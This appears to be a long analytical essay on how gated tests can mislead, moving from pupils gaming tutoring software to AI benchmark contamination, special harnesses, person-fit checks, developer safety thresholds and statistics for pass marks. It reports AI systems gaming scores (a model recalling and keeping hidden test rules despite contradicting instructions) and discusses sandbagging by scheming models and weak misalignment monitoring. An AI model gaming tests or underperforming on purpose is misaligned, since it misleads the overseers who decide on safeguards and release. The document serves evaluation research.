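Tutoring software often works like a game with gates, where the pupil must enter the right answer to go on but can ask for hints and try repeatedly. Some pupils get through without learning by clicking for hints until the program reveals the answer, or by entering 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until something works. Baker, Corbett and colleagues called this "gaming the system" in their 2004 paper *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*. They distinguish it from cheating because it exploits loopholes without breaking a rule. According to *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, researchers have also seen it in educational games, and 10 to 40 percent of students do it, depending on the system.

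Baker and colleagues watched 70 pupils, aged about 12 to 14, during a short computer lesson on scatterplots. Gaming the system took up 3 percent of the time, and observers saw 24 percent of the pupils do it at least once. Pupils who gamed more tended to score lower on a test after the lesson. This correlation (−0.38) was about as strong as the one between prior knowledge and test score (0.32). Chatting took up 11 percent of the time and had no significant relation to the scores, so lost time alone doesn't explain the result.

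The pupils who gamed most had known very little at the start. The fairest comparison is therefore with pupils who started equally low and never gamed:

| Group | Pupils | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed often | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never gamed, low score before | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Never gamed, all | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The gap between 44 and 68 percent is large, but with only eight pupils in the first group it could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Something else, such as a dislike of the subject, could also have caused both the gaming and the low scores. Still, all these pupils had completed the same lesson, so a record of completed steps would have made them look alike.

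Gaming the system can take effort. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had ten students think aloud while using a chemistry tutor (*Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*). While gaming, the students often spoke at greater length and were more likely to notice their errors, but they planned less. Ten students are too few to support firm conclusions. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which features of the software, such as confusing toolbars and abstract hints, explained up to 56 percent of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as traits such as interest in mathematics did. If so, unearned passes often result from the level's design, and a designer can reduce them by fixing it.

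### Detecting gaming from the record

Researchers also train programs to recognise gaming in the software's logs, for instance from several very quick actions in a row. *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, by Baker, Corbett and colleagues, describes a detector for pupils who gamed and learned little. Given one such pupil and one who never gamed, it correctly identified which was which 85 percent of the time. With the next year's pupils, it was right 76 percent of the time. Detectors trained on one lesson and applied to another were right only 53 to 55 percent of the time, close to guessing, although observers had noticed no real difference in how pupils gamed the two lessons.

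Detectors can also go out of date. In *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, Levin, Baker and colleagues trained several detectors on data from 2005 and tested them on 2021 data from a later version of the same tutoring software. A simple decision tree fell only from 74 to 72 percent on a similar measure. A newer algorithm, XGBoost, fell from 76 to 33 percent, which is worse than guessing. The new data contained only 31 examples of gaming, so these figures are rough, but XGBoost's drop is too large to be due to chance.

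A detector can misclassify progress as gaming. In *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, Huang, Dang and colleagues applied a well-tested detector to an algebra tutor and found no link between gaming and learning. In one version of the tutor, students who seemed to game more got better final scores. The detector flagged far more gaming on tasks with drop-down menus, which came late in that version, and stronger students reached more of them. Any series of gated levels can produce this error, because only stronger takers reach the later levels.

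Huang and colleagues used a method modelled on item response theory (IRT) to correct estimates of how much each student games the system. A student gets a high estimate for gaming where few others do, just as IRT gives a high ability estimate for passing what few others pass. The corrected estimates were more closely linked to learning than the uncorrected ones in all three datasets.

Discouraging gaming helps only in part. On Kupei, a Chinese learning platform, some students raced through practice sets until the questions repeated, then entered the answers they remembered. Others opened a set, left to find the answers elsewhere and came back. In *A Multi-Pronged Redesign to Reduce Gaming the System*, Li, Zou and colleagues limited how often students could practise a concept before a 36-hour pause, warned them before their last chance of the day, and required some of them to review the material.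 In mathematics, the average frequency of leaving to find answers fell from 0.085 to 0.031. The average frequency of memorising answers fell only from 0.040 to 0.032, a drop that could be due to chance. The study compared two successive periods without a control group, so other changes may have contributed.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions, much as an exam paper might leak to students. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts text better, and a model that has been trained on a question and its answer often enough may reproduce the answer without working it out.

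OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports evidence that models had memorized parts of the benchmark, a set of 500 tasks from public software projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a bug and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three leading models from different developers, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't require. GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that a later version had introduced the setting.

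*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote the next test questions in order, with the correct answers. For HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it reproduced 96 percent of the problems with their reference solutions, including a misspelling of "example". None of this text was in its input, so the model had almost certainly trained on it.

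The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, counting every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Ordinary average | Leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, but this rule is harsh because the model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 85.4 percent leaked and the score fell from 98.6 to 14.2, so ERNIE got about 97 percent of the remaining questions right. Either the leak hardly raised the score, or the remaining questions had also leaked without the researchers noticing. The study proves that ERNIE saw the questions, but not how much that helped.

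In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much a model's score rises when its training includes the facts that determine the answers. He wrote 2,048 tasks with four options each, where the right option depends on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out. He gave two copies of a model extra training, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared them on every task. The copy that hadn't seen a fact was right about 25 percent of the time, the same as guessing. Seeing the fact raised this by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of task. Perfect recall would have added 75 points, so the models seem to have used only 4 to 14 percent of the facts, although each had appeared dozens of times in the training.

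These figures aren't a general correction for contaminated scores, because in an ordinary test a model can also solve questions by skill. A model that would score 97 percent without contamination can gain only three percentage points from it. Contamination therefore distorts the result most where the model would otherwise have failed, which is where an evaluator looks for its limit.

A ladder could also mislead if some levels leaked into training data more than others. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to leak, because specialists write the hard ones under controlled conditions and fewer copies circulate. A model could then pass the low levels from memory and fail the first level that had not leaked, and the evaluator would mistake that level for the limit of its ability. ERNIE's results fit this argument only partly. The model reproduced none of HellaSwag,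 a test of common sense, but 35 percent of the main set of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Leakage probably depends more on how widely people have copied a test than on how hard it is.

### Practice on lookalike tasks

A developer can prepare a model for a test without seeing its questions. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could have happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, which consist of coloured grid puzzles. A model generates more puzzles of the same kind and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, few of the test's private puzzles would be unfamiliar to the model.

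The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened, on purpose or by accident. In one test, it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers and a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as the ARC-AGI puzzles do. The model had clearly learned the format, but it could have done so from the public puzzles and the many discussions of them, so this is weak evidence of deliberate practice.

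Slightly changing familiar tasks is a better test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares results on 89 programming tasks with results on versions whose requirements or starting code other researchers had altered. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. The altered tasks could also be harder, which may explain some of the drop.

The human counterpart is coaching. Baker and colleagues point out that companies teach students how questions on the SAT, an American college admission test, are constructed so that they can guess better, and that most people accept this. Coaching can also be real practice, and whether that spoils a test depends on what the levels are for. A pupil who has done a thousand similar sums can add, so the pass is genuine. But ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player learns something new, and it can't measure that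 properly if the player has practised on similar games. If the levels are a series of hacking exercises, a model trained on thousands of similar ones may have become good at hacking, and an evaluator who dismissed its passes as the result of special training could miss a real danger. The scale of a model's training has no human counterpart, since no pupil can work through millions of practice papers.

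### A harness built for particular games

Special preparation can also go into the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses while they knew only three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on all the public games. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one from Duke University. In the game bp35, it scored 0 percent with or without that harness.

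*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with such harnesses on known games doesn't carry over to unknown ones. The example fits this conclusion poorly, because neither tr87 nor bp35 is among the three games the paper lists. By the paper's own account, the harness carried over very well to one new game and not at all to another. The safer conclusion is that a strategy written by people can be decisive in the games it fits, so a score on one game is a poor guide to the score on the next.

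The foundation also released an extreme example, a harness that replays recorded human moves and scores 100 percent on all the public games. This is like a pupil copying out someone else's answers. The Duke harness is more like a tutor's written instructions for a certain type of problem. Pupils usually can't take such instructions into an exam, but a model always needs some harness, so someone has to decide how much of the designers' thinking the harness may contain.

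### Aiming at the score

In the remaining case, the test-taker satisfies the scoring rule without doing what the rule is meant to reward, as when a pupil ticks every box until the program accepts the answer. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation gives only a hypothetical example, in which people need 20 moves to finish a level and an AI finds a flaw that lets it finish in two.

Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, provides a documented case. One task calls for a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't say how high or low each voice may go. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list the task's instructions, gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. It also stated such hidden rules unprompted while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3, as counted by an automatic judge with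 one attempt per task. In an earlier audit, the model kept applying a rule from the hidden tests even after the auditors had changed the task's instructions to contradict it.

A scoring rule can also reward a crude habit. A model can get full marks on a test of only harmful requests by refusing everything. A second test with harmless requests reveals this habit, but only if the evaluator reports the two scores separately.

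### What the defences leave open

Developers can search their training data for test questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a typical search. A program looks for any run of eight words or word fragments that a training document shares with a test question, extends the match as far as it goes, and gives more weight to rare phrases. The developers then remove the matching documents. They acknowledge that this misses paraphrased or translated questions.

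Rewording the test questions doesn't solve the problem either. In Singh's experiment, paraphrasing left the advantage from exposure almost unchanged, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. Deeper changes, such as a different data layout, clearly reduced the advantage in two of the four combinations of model and task type and hardly changed it in the other two, leaving it at 2.8 to 5.6 points. A large drop on reworded questions suggests contamination, but a steady score doesn't prove there was none.

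Private tasks that differ from the public ones protect against leaks, practice on similar tasks and specialised harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 has 110 private games that share few mechanics with its 25 public ones. Its developers also checked whether one program could solve two games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, which would probably mean the games were too similar. But the private games are also meant to be harder, so a lower score on them doesn't by itself show that a system was specially prepared for the public ones. The foundation wants its official results to cover only systems without such preparation, but outsiders can hardly verify this without seeing the training data.

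Random-play checks make sure that luck alone isn't enough to pass a level. The foundation's software maps the situations a player can reach in a level and estimates how often random moves would win. The limit is 1 in 10,000, except on tutorial levels. The chance of a lucky win grows with the number of attempts. On the first level of ls20, where the odds are 1 in 355, a random player has a 25 percent chance of winning at least once in 100 attempts. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 1 percent. The check doesn't cover systematic search, such as a pupil entering 1, 2, 3, 4 or a program trying every move and remembering which ones failed.

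Caps limit how much an exploit can raise a score, but they don't detect the exploit. Without the cap, the imaginary two-move solution would earn 100 times the normal score for its level, which could hide failures in many other games. With the cap, it earns 1.15 times the normal score, which is still more than an honest player who matches the human baseline would earn.

### Improbable patterns of answers

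Person-fit statistics look for takers whose results don't fit their ability. A taker at θ = 0 on the five-level Rasch ladder with difficulties from −2 to 2 has a 21 percent chance of passing exactly levels 1 to 3. The chance of passing exactly levels 3 to 5 is only 0.05 percent, although the number of passes is the same. A common person-fit statistic puts this on a standard scale:

z = (ln L − E) / S

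L is the probability of the taker's exact pattern, and E and S are the average and standard deviation of ln L for takers of the same ability. z is 0.9 for the first pattern and −4.5 for the second. In human testing, a very low z can be a sign of cheating or carelessness.

Checking for models that fail easy levels but pass hard ones is useless if models must pass each level before trying the next, because that pattern can't occur. The check also depends on how difficulty was calibrated. If most models in the reference group had seen a hard question in training, it would be rated easy, and a new model that passed it from memory wouldn't stand out.

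The statistic from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caught most models that were instructed to be more cautious on some questions of a safety test. It flagged only 35 percent of runs in which the model was more cautious throughout the test, because such a model looks like an ordinary model with a different level of ability. Comparing the model's results with its earlier ones caught 84 percent of these runs, but a new model has no earlier results to compare.

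False alarms are another problem, because the statistic also flags 10 percent of ordinary models. If 10 models in 1,000 behaved differently on part of a test and the statistic flagged 9 of them, it would also flag 99 of the other 990, so only one in twelve flagged models would be a real case.

### Failing a level despite having the skill

A test can also reject correct work. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and could require a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had requested.

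About 82 of the 500 tasks were flawed. If no correct solution could pass them, the highest score a model could legitimately earn would be about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent. Flaws in the test probably explain much of what looked like a limit of the models. Contamination makes this worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a flawed task that an equally capable model fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

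Tutoring software has scored learners unfairly in a similar way. Levin and colleagues report that the software they studied used to count any hint request on a first attempt as a wrong answer. A careful pupil who only wanted to check the goal of a step therefore looked less able. By 2021, the software counted only the last hint, which reveals the answer, as an error.

Weak elicitation can also make a model fail a level when it has the skill. On tr87, a model that scored 0 percent could play almost the whole game as efficiently as people when given suitable help. The ARC Prize Foundation cites this result as a warning against special harnesses, but it also shows that a score of 0 percent can be weak evidence that a model lacks the skill.

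A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, perhaps by deliberately doing worse than it would in use. Baker's *Gaming the System* describes similar behaviour in pupils, who stop gaming when the teacher tells them to and typically start again as soon as the teacher walks away. The 2026 study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggests that the pattern of a model's answers can reveal crude attempts to behave differently in a test. But the models in the study were following instructions, which probably made them easier to catch than a model with its own reasons. They were also trying to look safer, not less capable, so the result is only indirect evidence about tests of capability.

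### Who gains from a pass or a failure

A learner normally gains by passing. A pupil moves on to the next lesson and a nurse gets a certificate, so the people who run the test mainly have to watch for unearned passes. The same is true when a developer advertises a model's score on a programming test. Leaked test questions, special preparation and generous settings all raise that score.

A developer often benefits when its model fails a test of dangerous capability. If the model fails to break into a network, for example, the developer may be able to release it sooner and with fewer safeguards. This can distort the result even when the developer is honest, because one who is satisfied with a failure has little reason to spend another month looking for a better harness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mention that a scheming model, meaning one that secretly pursues its own aims, might do badly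 on purpose so that its developer releases it too early. AI researchers call this sandbagging, a word borrowed from golf, where some players play badly on purpose to get a more generous handicap. Learners rarely do this, and the methods of educational testing mostly assume that the taker is trying.

Evaluators should therefore look hardest for the error that would benefit the people with a stake in the result. If a model passes a test of useful skills, evaluators should check for leaks and try altered tasks. If it fails a test of dangerous skills, they should give it better tools and more attempts, and have someone other than the developer try to get it to succeed.

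People being tested also adapt to the checks. Baker and colleagues saw pupils teach each other new ways to game the software, and warned that a gaming detector would soon stop working if the program's response gave pupils a reason to outwit it. A developer who kept adjusting a model until its person-fit statistic looked normal would likewise make that statistic useless, even if they only meant to fix a fault.

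## Using levels to decide what to test and when to act

Even if all of a model's passes and failures are genuine, the level it reaches helps people decide what to do only if the levels correspond to what the model could do outside the test. This is the fifth assumption behind inferring capability from levels. How close the correspondence must be depends on the consequences of a wrong decision.

### What a gate decides

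A gate in a game determines which exercise comes next. If it holds a pupil back by mistake, she does a few more sums she can already do. If it lets her through too early, she struggles for a few minutes, and her next results show that she needs easier problems. Both errors do little harm, and more play corrects them.

When a model passes a level in a test of dangerous capabilities, its developer may have to run more expensive tests, add safeguards or delay the release, so a false alarm can waste weeks of work. Missing a capability can be far worse, because the public may get a dangerous system without the safeguards it needs, and the developer can't take back the weights if it has published them.

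A failure can let a release go ahead, so it needs at least as much evidence as a pass. But testing that stops at the first failed level provides much less evidence for a failure than for a pass.

### How three developers define their thresholds

AI developers base their safety policies on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for new precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies.

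Anthropic's early policies worked much like a gated game. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version linked each capability level to a set of safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the release of a model that was far enough below the threshold, or that had passed it but had the required safeguards in place.

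Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July after a February rewrite of the policy, has four thresholds. One covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and another covers help with new kinds. The third covers AI systems with so much access and responsibility that they could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. The fourth covers AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

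Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is under control, with test results as part of the evidence. It publishes its own arguments in a Risk Report every three to six months. Its policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

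A model crosses the threshold for AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, to two years' progress in one, and automation is a plausible major cause. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

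Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps more of the level structure. A Critical Capability Level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that can arise at lower levels of ability. Google uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to either kind of level.

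Google also sets alert thresholds, which should warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but if the model is still far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold instead. If an assessment finds that a model has reached no critical level, Google considers the model's risk acceptable for further development and release.

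OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds in each area of risk, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could create unprecedented routes. OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends how to apply these rules. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the framework gives no details of the tests. It also notes that a High rating leads to protections against both theft and misuse in biology and cybersecurity, but only to security controls in AI self-improvement.

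In August 2026, OpenAI's tests of Astra, then an unreleased model, showed large advances in hacking. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before from a few days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had crossed the threshold, but it considered being unable to rule this out reason enough to warn the public. A ladder that reports only the highest level passed cannot show that a higher level has yet to be ruled out.

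### From test tasks to effects in the world

These thresholds describe effects in the world, such as replacing a research staff, and tests can only approximate them, sometimes poorly. In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise, mistakes that would waste a lot of a researcher's time however well they could program.

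The 38 tasks were also not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. METR therefore relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests itself.

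Developers can sometimes avoid the gap by observing the effect directly. Anthropic's second criterion for AI research is the speed of AI progress. Google likewise may use its own success in speeding up AI research as evidence about its models. It argues this is reasonable because outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does, whereas attackers might put more effort than Google's testers into getting dangerous help from a model.

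Direct observation can't replace tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, since nobody should wait for an attack to find out. Even when the concern is AI speeding up research, observation gives little early warning, because the speed-up has begun by the time anyone can measure it. The cause may also be unclear, since more staff or computing power could have the same effect.

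Even evaluators with access to internal data can't always tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could not be certain, even though it had seen a private version of the report and extensive other data.

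### When safety rests on what a model can't do

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a claim about limited capability as one part of a larger argument. In discussing misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, the report first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic concludes that the risk is low.

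In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with this conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

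The argument therefore depended mostly on one of its several lines of defence. If the models were more capable than the tests indicated, only the defences that the reviewers trusted less would remain. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

Anthropic's policy allows this kind of argument. Anthropic writes that while the risk of sabotage is merely plausible, the case for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations". That is sensible for a weak model, but the argument weakens as models improve, and the tests behind it may stop working at the same time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and that its best task-based tests of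 automated research had saturated. Anthropic also lists two limitations: its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

### Irregular's method for assigning levels

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes how to assign a capability level from test results without a gate. Irregular recommends using a separate set of tests at each difficulty level and running each test several times. The evaluator then plots the share of successful attempts at each level as a curve, which is typically close to 100 percent for easy tasks, drops in the middle and approaches zero for the hardest.

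To turn the curve into one number, the evaluator picks a success rate in advance, such as 10 percent, and finds the difficulty at which the curve crosses it. Irregular acknowledges that this loses information but considers a single number necessary for many practical decisions.

The next step is to compare a model's levels with the abilities needed to cause each kind of harm. Several combinations of abilities may make the same harm possible, and a model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of any one of them. Irregular gives the example of an autonomous attack on a large corporate network. A model that can only write deceptive emails to chosen targets is irrelevant to this threat, but the risk is very different if it also knows the basics of exploiting flaws and moving between machines inside the network.

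For example, suppose an attack requires at least level 3 in writing deceptive emails and level 2 in moving through a network. A model at level 5 in deception and level 1 in network movement can't carry it out. One more level in network movement would make the attack possible, but even two more levels in deception would not. A single score that combined both skills could easily hide this.

Linking the levels to steps in a particular attack addresses the fifth assumption better than a general scale of hacking ability does. But it depends on setting the requirements correctly, and Irregular's article doesn't explain how to do that. If the real attack needs only level 1 in moving through a network, the model in the example is already dangerous, even if the evaluator measured its skills accurately.

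### A model that fails level 3 but can pass level 4

Suppose an evaluator has a ladder of five levels with ten tasks each, and a model needs seven successes to pass a level. This invented model has an uneven set of abilities and is better at level 4 than at level 3:

| Level | True success rate | Chance of passing if tested | Chance that a test with gates gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% | 100% |
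| 2 | 90% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 40% | 5.5% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 80% | 87.9% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.1% | 4.7% |

The chance of passing is the sum of the chances of getting exactly seven, eight, nine and ten tasks right. At level 4 these are 20.1, 30.2, 26.8 and 10.7 percent, and the unrounded values add up to 87.9 percent.

If the test stops at the first failure, the evaluator reports level 2 about 93 percent of the time. The model reaches level 4 only about 5 percent of the time, although it would pass that level 88 percent of the time if tested on it. Repeating the test doesn't reveal the problem. Three independent runs have an 81 percent chance of all ending at level 2, so the evaluator would probably become more confident in a misleading result.

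Irregular's method would reveal the dip because it tests every level. But the single number would still depend on the success rate chosen as the cut-off. The curve stays above a 10 percent cut-off, so the model is at level 5 or above. It crosses a 50 percent cut-off three times: down between levels 2 and 3, up between 3 and 4, and down again between 4 and 5.

Irregular expects a curve that doesn't rise with difficulty, so its rule doesn't cover this case. An evaluator worried about danger should use the crossing at the highest difficulty, and one who wants to know how far to rely on the model should use the crossing at the lowest. Either way, the evaluator should publish the whole curve, because "level 2" and "level 5" could both be accurate for the same model.

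### Zero successes in ten attempts

Suppose a model fails all ten tasks at level 5. If its true success rate is *p* and the results are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.26. At any higher success rate, ten failures in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so the 95 percent upper bound is about 26 percent. An evaluator who writes "the model can't do level 5 tasks" may therefore be describing a model that can do about a quarter of them.

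Lower bounds require many more tasks:

| Failures in a row, with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten tasks are too few to conclude that a model is below a level if the cut-off is a 10 percent success rate, as in Irregular's example. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10 percent fails all ten tasks 35 percent of the time.

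An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. At a success rate of 26 percent, ten independent attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one. Real attempts are often not independent, though, as GPT-5's mostly all-or-nothing results on METR's two-hour tasks suggest. Retrying the same target may then be useless, although an attacker could look for an easier one.

The bound also accounts only for bad luck in the choice and outcome of the tasks, not for a poor harness, deliberate underperformance, or real situations that differ from the test. Running 299 tasks in an unsuitable harness would produce a low bound that could still be wrong.

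### Pass marks and the cost of errors

The pass mark determines which error is more common. Suppose a capable model solves 50 percent of the tasks at some level and a harmless one solves 10 percent, and the evaluator considers the two equally likely beforehand. Missing a capable model costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. With ten tasks, the possible pass marks have these consequences, where a cost of 1 is the cost of one false alarm:

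| Pass mark | Capable model fails | Harmless model passes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 82.8% | under 0.01% | 8.3 |
| 5 | 37.7% | 0.2% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 5.5% | 7.0% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 26.4% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 65.1% | 0.34 |

A pass mark of two gives the lowest average harm from errors. A pass mark of seven might suit a certificate for useful work, but here it would miss more than four out of five capable models. If both errors are equally bad, the best mark is three, and if a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss, it is five. An evaluator therefore needs to decide how bad each error is before choosing a sensible pass mark.

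How much a false alarm matters depends on what a pass triggers. If a pass leads only to more tests, a low pass mark is reasonable even though many harmless models will pass. If it delays a release by several months, the developer will want better evidence. A cheap test with a low pass mark can therefore decide which models get a more expensive one. Google's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose, and Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to supplement the threshold for automated research with others that are earlier or easier to measure and have less demanding consequences.

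Using more tasks reduces both errors. With 30 tasks and a pass mark of eight, the capable model in the example fails less than 1 percent of the time, and the harmless one passes less than 1 percent of the time. If the tasks are expensive, an evaluator can run the larger set only at the levels where the result would change a decision.

### When to stop and when to look higher

Within a level, an evaluator can stop as soon as the result is certain. If the pass mark is seven out of ten, that happens after seven successes or four failures. The model from the example would need about seven tasks on level 1 and about five on level 5. Stopping early doesn't change which models pass, but it makes the estimated success rate for the level less precise.

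Skipping the levels above a failure is riskier. The evaluator should sample some of the higher tasks unless those levels require the step that the model failed, or the result has no important consequences.

One simple rule after a model fails a level is to try three tasks at each remaining level and complete all ten at any level where it solves at least one. The example model has a 99 percent chance of solving at least one of three tasks at level 4, and its chance of both reaching the full test at that level and passing it rises from about 5 to 88 percent. The rule would use between 46 and 47 tasks on average, compared with 31 for the test that stops at the first failure and 50 for the whole ladder.

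That saves little for this model. But a model that passed levels 1 and 2, failed level 3 and could do nothing at levels 4 and 5 would need only 36 tasks, so the savings come mainly from models that can't do the higher-level tasks. Three tasks are enough to detect a strong ability, but they can easily miss one that rarely succeeds, since a model with a 20 percent success rate fails all three about half the time.

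The evaluator can also set a lower threshold for continuing than for reporting. If two successes were enough to move on, the example model would reach level 4 about 95 percent of the time, and the evaluator could still require seven successes before describing the model as reliable at that level. Computerized adaptive testing wouldn't remove the need for such a rule, because a program designed to measure a single ability would mostly select tasks near the model's apparent limit and might never include one from level 4.

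### When to test again

A test result applies to a specific model and setup, so changing either can make it out of date. Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it checks whether capabilities have grown substantially and whether that growth could undermine its earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It may run a lighter version of its early warning tests to find out.

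Besides its regular reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already covered. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models, because some risks begin before public release.

An alert threshold should be further below the critical level when progress is faster or tests are less frequent. The length of the software tasks that models can finish has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months. If the critical level were tasks that take a person 160 hours, an evaluator who tested every six months would need an alert at about 50 hours. With tests every three months, an alert at about 90 hours would be enough.

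If progress became twice as fast, growth over six months would be tenfold, and the alert would have to move down to 16 hours. Google plans to test more often or change its alert thresholds if its safety buffer seems too small. These calculations assume steady growth, but a jump in ability could carry a model past both thresholds between two tests.

A new harness can cause such a jump without any change to the model, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Evaluators should therefore repeat the tests when a much better harness appears, even if the model has been on sale for months. Google tries to anticipate this by giving models suitable software and computing power in its tests, so that the results also cover systems others are likely to build.

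### The case for simple fixed levels

A ladder with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed pass mark costs less to run than these more flexible methods, and its rule can be public. If the rule requires two successes out of ten at level 4 and the model has three, there is little to argue about. A developer who has committed to the rule in advance will also find it harder to reinterpret the result just before an important release.

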